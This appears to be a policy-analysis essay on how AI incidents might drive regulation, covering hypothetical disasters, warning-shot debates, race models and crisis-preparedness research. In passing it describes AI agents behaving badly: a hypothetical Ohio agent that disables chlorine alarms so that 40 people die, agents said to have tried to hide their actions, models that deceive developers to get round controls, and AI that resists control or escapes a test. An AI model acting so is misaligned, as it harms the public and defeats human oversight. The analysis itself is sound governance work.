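If Congress passes a law in 2027, it will be difficult to tell how much the Hugging Face incident contributed. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that one bipartisan Senate bill was motivated largely by the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. In November, computer failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and elsewhere renewed fears about AI and cybersecurity, although officials said they had found no cyberattack.

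## What does this research predict for a more harmful AI incident?

A more harmful AI incident would probably get more attention than the break-in at Hugging Face, but we could not predict from the amount of harm alone whether laws would change. Past disasters suggest assuming by default that any one incident will change no national law. The odds of a change depend on a few features of the incident and of the country reacting to it.

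### Predictions for six features

Each row of this table assumes that everything else about the incident stays the same.

| Feature | Attention | Beliefs | Policy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the harm falls | Highest in the countries harmed | Shift most there; elsewhere, distance matters little | New rules at home; a treaty only if the harm crosses borders | Moderate for rules at home, weak for treaties |
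| Whose system caused it | High wherever people make or use the system | Other countries blame the maker; its own country blames the user or bad luck | Other countries restrict the system before the maker's country does | Weak: mainly the 737 MAX and official statements after Fukushima |
| How visible the harm is | Faster and greater if people can see it | Less room to call it a near miss | More likely to end a deadlock | Moderate, but mostly American |
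| How clear the cause is | Little difference at first | Move the same way if clear; may move apart if not | Temporary precautions either way; lasting rules are harder if unclear | Good for beliefs, weak for policy |
| Whether a remedy is ready | Little difference | Little difference | Faster change, usually to the existing proposal | Fairly strong, but from famous cases |
| Stage of domestic politics | Greater if a major party takes up the issue | Each party's supporters may follow its leaders | Change if whoever was blocking it changes position | Moderate: few countries, mostly democracies |

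The table has no row for the number of deaths because death tolls predicted policy poorly in the studies of natural hazards. Simon MacDougall made a similar point while moderating a panel discussion in Dublin about which "shock event" might lead to AI regulation. He said that the biggest event does not always drive new rules, and that timing, public pressure and media reaction matter too (Bracy 2026, *AI risks are here*).

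Gill Whitehead of Oxford University told the same panel that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children", so more incidents involving children would lead to more regulation. This is plausible, but American school shootings rarely change gun laws despite the intense grief and anger they cause. Andrew Strait of Britain's AI Security Institute added that harm to children from chatbots is hard to trace. With social media, governments had enough evidence to act only after whistleblowers and companies' internal studies provided it.

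### Deaths in one American state

Suppose that in spring 2027 an AI agent made by an American company is managing maintenance for water utilities in Ohio. It switches off chlorine alarms that keep interrupting its work. Thousands of people fall ill and 40 die. Within a week the company hands over logs of what the agent did.

The incident would dominate American news for weeks, and most Americans would become more worried about AI. They would still disagree about the lesson, and the logs would be consistent with both sides' accounts. The company's defenders would ask why a utility let software control its safety alarms, while critics would ask why the model treated an alarm as an obstacle.

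Agencies and states would probably act before Congress because they already have some powers. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a major fuel pipeline, and petrol stations in the south-eastern United States ran dry. Within three weeks a federal agency had ordered pipeline companies to report cyberattacks. Congress took ten months to pass a broader reporting law. States also moved quickly after the Hugging Face incident. Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records, and Alabama later issued a subpoena, Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. Dempsey cautions that much of the activity since July "may be churn".

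Congress could draw on existing bills, though their sponsors would have to reintroduce them in the new session. The president could veto any bill that passed. A narrow law on AI in water systems, or on reporting incidents, therefore looks much more likely than limits on developing advanced models. No study can supply the odds, but as a rough judgement, the chance of binding federal rules for water utilities within a year might be 75 percent, and the chance of a law limiting development 20 percent. The chance of limits on development would rise sharply if the president's own supporters turned against the AI industry, as German Christian Democrats turned against nuclear power.

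Other countries would react less than the United States. The European Commission could use its existing powers to demand information from the company. Chinese media would probably present the deaths as an American failure, but China's regulators might still check their own utilities. The American nuclear regulator did something similar after Fukushima, when it played down the accident's relevance but ordered improvements. A treaty would be unlikely, just as none followed Three Mile Island. American and European rules might still become more alike, because the United States starts with fewer.

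It would count against these predictions if China banned such agents because of deaths in Ohio, or if Congress quickly passed a strict general law that nobody had proposed before.

### Payments fail in several countries

Suppose card payments and bank transfers fail for three days in the United States, China, Germany and Brazil. Investigators find AI agents inside the banks' networks. American officials suspect a Chinese model, Chinese officials suspect an American one that escaped from a test, and a criminal gang might have modified either model.

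The emergency measures would probably be similar everywhere. Within days, regulators would tell banks to disconnect AI agents from their payment systems, regardless of who made the agents. Aviation regulators grounded the 737 MAX before they knew why it had crashed, and a bank can disconnect an agent without knowing where it came from. Countries would take longer to lift the restrictions, and would do so at different times.

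Governments would agree more than before that AI agents can disrupt a banking system, but they might disagree even more about whose AI was dangerous.

The chances of a lasting agreement are harder to judge. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) compares three earlier crises to find out when a crisis produces international rules. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, and to stricter rules on banks' capital. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, which disrupted British hospitals, changed how Britain handles cyber emergencies but produced few international rules, because no international body had the authority or a plan. Wilkinson and colleagues think COVID-19 produced few lasting arrangements for handling similar threats.

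According to this research, a crisis is more likely to lead to durable rules if the problem is undeniable, it harms all the major powers equally, experts in the affected sector already have authority, and institutions for cooperation exist. Countries are less likely to agree if the crisis's origins are disputed or there is a convenient culprit.

Three cases with known outcomes cannot show which of these features matter most. Equal harm is probably unnecessary, since the United States received very little fallout from Chernobyl and still signed both conventions. There is better evidence that existing institutions matter, because this also fits the five conditions from the wider set of disasters discussed earlier.

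The payments failure harms both powers, and the Financial Stability Board already brings their financial authorities together. But the failure's origin is disputed, and each government has a rival to blame. The most likely result is an agreement among central banks and finance ministries to report such attacks and keep technical experts in contact. Inspections of AI laboratories would be much less likely. Each country might also ban the other's models from its banks and pay for its own, so both would have stricter rules, but different ones.

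If the agents had disrupted electricity instead, agreement might take longer. Power cuts are at least as visible as failed payments, but electricity regulators have no global body with the same standing.

### Would a warning shot bring regulation?

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about how much a warning shot would push governments to act. Some industry leaders seem to expect a lot. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, told NDTV that the head of one leading AI company privately saw a Chernobyl-scale disaster as the best case, "because that would get governments to regulate". Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* includes the same account from Russell and adds the executive's reasoning that governments would otherwise not step in at all.

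Chernobyl is an odd example for this argument because the treaties that followed it let each country choose its own detailed safety rules and decide whether to have reactors at all. Government limits on the most powerful AI systems would require a much bigger change than those treaties did.

Campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that a disaster brings little change unless people have organised beforehand. They say the public needs to know in advance what such an event would mean and what to do about it. Otherwise the likely result is confusion, with the first reports blaming a software fault and people losing interest before a months-long investigation ends. They also object to hoping for a disaster, since they are working to prevent one.

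Much of the record suggests that organised groups help turn a disaster into policy change. Earthquakes, which an organised group of specialists worked on, changed the debate in Congress more than hurricanes did, and German protesters in 2011 wanted to restore an earlier nuclear phase-out law. But almost every long-running dispute has organised campaigners, even the disputes that a disaster leaves unchanged, so finding them before a reform does not show that they were necessary. Japan had huge anti-nuclear rallies in 2012 but still elected a government that favoured nuclear power.

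Prior campaigning also seems to matter less for temporary measures. No movement had campaigned to close schools before March 2020 or to ground the 737 MAX before its first crash. Officials had the power to act and feared the consequences of not acting. Campaigning probably matters most for permanent rules that impose costs on a powerful industry.

If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* is more pessimistic. It calls it a fantasy that a big enough shock would make the world suddenly behave sensibly. It says humanity might respond minimally or in a way that backfires, and gives the response to COVID-19 as an example. The example only partly fits, because governments responded to the pandemic quickly and on an enormous scale but did much less to prevent the next one. This suggests that governments may stop an AI system that is causing harm but leave the development of similar systems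 largely alone.

Others think past disasters are the wrong comparison because a sufficiently dangerous AI could kill political leaders too. An oil spill or a reactor accident rarely threatens a president's life, so politicians can wait until the public forces them to act. If they understood that AI threatened them personally, they might treat it like a possible war and act before a disaster happened, as governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one.

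But they did so by building nuclear weapons. American officials started the wartime bomb programme partly because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons, but they could not agree on inspections or on who would give up what first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. After the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to war in October 1962, the two countries reached more limited agreements, setting up an emergency hotline the following June and banning most nuclear tests in August.

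So personal danger can make leaders act, but they may fear the rival more than the technology. AI could be different because a system that escaped control would threaten its owner too, whereas a bomb remains under its owner's control. That argument works only on leaders who think losing control is a real possibility. Leaders who think it very unlikely may still need a warning that gives them strong evidence before they change course.

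An incident could even speed up AI development. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, it harmed nobody but showed Americans what Soviet rockets could do. Within a year the United States had created NASA and a military research agency and passed a law to fund science education. A serious AI incident would similarly show what AI can do as well as how dangerous it is. A general who saw AI agents disable a payment system might want better defences, or might want similar agents for the military.

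*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* supports this worry with a mathematical model of a race to build AI that matches human abilities across the board. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a disaster harms both sides, whoever causes it. Here is a simplified version. Let *W* be the prize, *D* the cost of a disaster, and *p* the chance that the winning system causes one. The winner can expect *W* − *pD* and the loser −*pD*. The advantage of winning is therefore

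(*W* − *pD*) − (−*pD*) = *W*,

however terrible the disaster would be. A warning shot that raises everyone's estimate of *D* gives neither side a reason to slow down alone.

A more harmful incident can give countries more reason to race if each trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If a country thinks its own system has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 10 percent chance, the advantage of winning becomes *W* + 0.05*D*, where *W* is the benefit of winning apart from any disaster and *D* is the harm a disaster would cause. This advantage grows as the disaster looks worse.

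The result depends on the assumption that somebody will win the race. Suppose both sides could stop together and get 0 each. If *W* is 10, *p* is 10 percent and each side has an even chance of winning, racing is worth 5 − 0.1*D* to each, which is 0 when *D* is 50 and −15 when *D* is 200. So a warning shot can make a joint halt much more attractive without making it safer to stop first. The paper accepts that a severe enough shock could matter if it led to outside rules, such as liability for damage, that changed what each side stood to gain.

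The model is an argument and provides no evidence about how governments behave. The 1963 hotline and test ban show that rivals can agree on limited measures, though neither agreement ended the arms race.

### Preparing before an incident

If having a remedy ready makes change more likely, people can prepare one before a disaster. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, in separate parts that governments could combine to suit the crisis. Their example is an American-led draft on hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The draft existed for years before governments agreed to cut the gases in 2016. This shows the value of a draft, but no sudden crisis produced the agreement. The conventions that followed Chernobyl are a better example because their negotiators built on guidelines the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published.

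Drafts can also prepare a country for the wrong event. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country's preparations did not allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to build capabilities that would help in many crises, instead of planning around the most likely one.

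They tested the idea on scenarios involving biological threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and the concentration of power. Each category had eight scenarios, one for every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm. For each scenario, they judged whether a government would need a given capability and whether the government could use it in time.

Existing institutions could handle parts of the biological and cyber crises without special preparation, but they looked much less ready for a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them could make the whole response fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful under most strategies. But mobilising institutions could stop a crisis outright in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent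 for containing a deployed system.

These figures are very tentative because the team's own members did the rating, and they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The list of questions is more useful for now: who would notice the incident, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let that agency shut a system down?

Officials also need to know when an incident is serious enough to involve other countries. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, proposed eight criteria for deciding this, including whether AI caused the harm, whether similar incidents have happened before, and whether containment needs international help. A few events, such as a developer losing control of a model, would trigger an immediate response before anyone was hurt. This provision copies the World Health Organization's rule that countries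 must report even one case of smallpox.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for an international response, two for an alert and three for neither. They found gaps, but we cannot estimate from this exercise how often the criteria would raise a false alarm or miss a serious case, because nobody had independently decided which incidents deserved a response.

Gomez and colleagues found that the EU's AI Act and California's law usually require companies to report an incident only after harm has occurred, though California makes an exception for models that deceive their developers to get round controls. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that New York has since adopted California's definition. It also explains that most official definitions of an AI incident leave out near misses. Near misses are often the least harmful warnings available,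 and air accident investigators routinely study them.

Emergency measures need preparation too. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to intervene, from cases where an AI actively resists control. Automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply, would suit accidents, but if an AI resisted control, officials would need measures they could tighten step by step. Gruetzemacher argues that governments could install circuit breakers now without losing much political support, and that countries would have to coordinate if an incident crossed borders.

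Breakers might be politically harder to adopt than this suggests, since companies would lose money whenever one tripped by mistake. Officials might also not know in the first hours which kind of incident they faced, and the framework does not cover detection. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend setting the conditions for emergency powers in advance, with courts and public scrutiny to prevent abuse.

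Preparation might help most with the disputed payments failure. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* recommends that governments use an established technical channel before publicly blaming anyone abroad, so that the two sides could exchange limited evidence and reduce the risk of escalation.

An invented example shows why the channel matters. Suppose American officials put the probability that the agents were American at 20 percent, while Chinese officials put it at 80. A log then turns up that is ten times more probable if the agents were American. If both sides trust it, the Americans move to 71 percent and the Chinese to 98, and the gap shrinks from 60 points to about 26. But suppose the log comes from China alone, and American officials see a 50 percent chance that China forged it. For them the likelihood ratio falls to

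(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) ÷ (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 1.8,

taking a genuine log as certain if the agents were American and a forged one as certain to point that way. The Americans then move only to 31 percent, and the gap grows to about 66 points. The same evidence brings the two governments together if they collect it jointly and pushes them apart if they don't.

Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Later guidelines for AI companies define four levels of severity and cover everything from prevention to recovery. Zhang and colleagues see China, the EU and some American states converging on the idea that developers should test for dangerous abilities and plan their safeguards in advance. But China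 does not yet require such plans, and its rules deal mainly with content and ordinary security.

Reporting deadlines also differ. The EU's code of practice gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. New York's law gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, and California's gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. After the payments failure, regulators could learn the same facts on different days.

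Researchers could measure such preparations now and see later whether they mattered. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares countries by whether they have arrangements between agencies and an emergency plan that covers AI, have held exercises since 2024, and have reviewed past incidents. A high score would not guarantee a good response, since plans can fail. But recording the scores before an incident would avoid the usual problem of identifying a country's strengths only after it has responded well.

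### Where past disasters are a poor guide

Most of the predictions come from studies of nuclear accidents, oil spills and natural hazards, and AI differs from all of them in ways that could change the results.

The main AI developers compete much more intensely than countries with reactors did. Germany could close its reactors without giving France a military advantage, but an American government that slowed AI development might think it was giving one to China. Even leaders who accepted that the danger was real could therefore have strong reasons not to act.

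The technology also changes faster than the law. Oil tankers changed little in the seventeen months it took to pass the Oil Pollution Act, but an AI company may have replaced the model that caused an incident before a committee finishes its hearings. This makes symbolic distancing easy, because the company can say, perhaps truthfully, that the new model does not have the old one's fault. Rules that name particular abilities or amounts of computing power could go out of date quickly, while duties to report incidents or keep logs would probably last longer.

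Some harm from AI may never occur as a distinct event. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around half a million people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues cite this as a continuing condition with no start date or single location. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused these problems, but if ChatGPT made even a small share of them worse, the harm could exceed that of many disasters without producing a focusing event. Gomez and colleagues suggest that regulators define a normal rate for such harms and respond when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud. An AI agent might also conceal its actions, as OpenAI's agents tried to in July, and investigators might then find the harm too late to connect it with its cause.

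About thirty countries operate nuclear reactors, but only a few have companies that can build the most advanced AI, and the United States and China are far ahead of the rest. Findings about how dozens of governments copy their neighbours may help us predict how countries will regulate the use of AI in hospitals or banks, but they are much less useful for predicting whether the United States and China will limit its development. Having so few parties could make an agreement easier to negotiate, as with the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1963, but either government could also prevent one.
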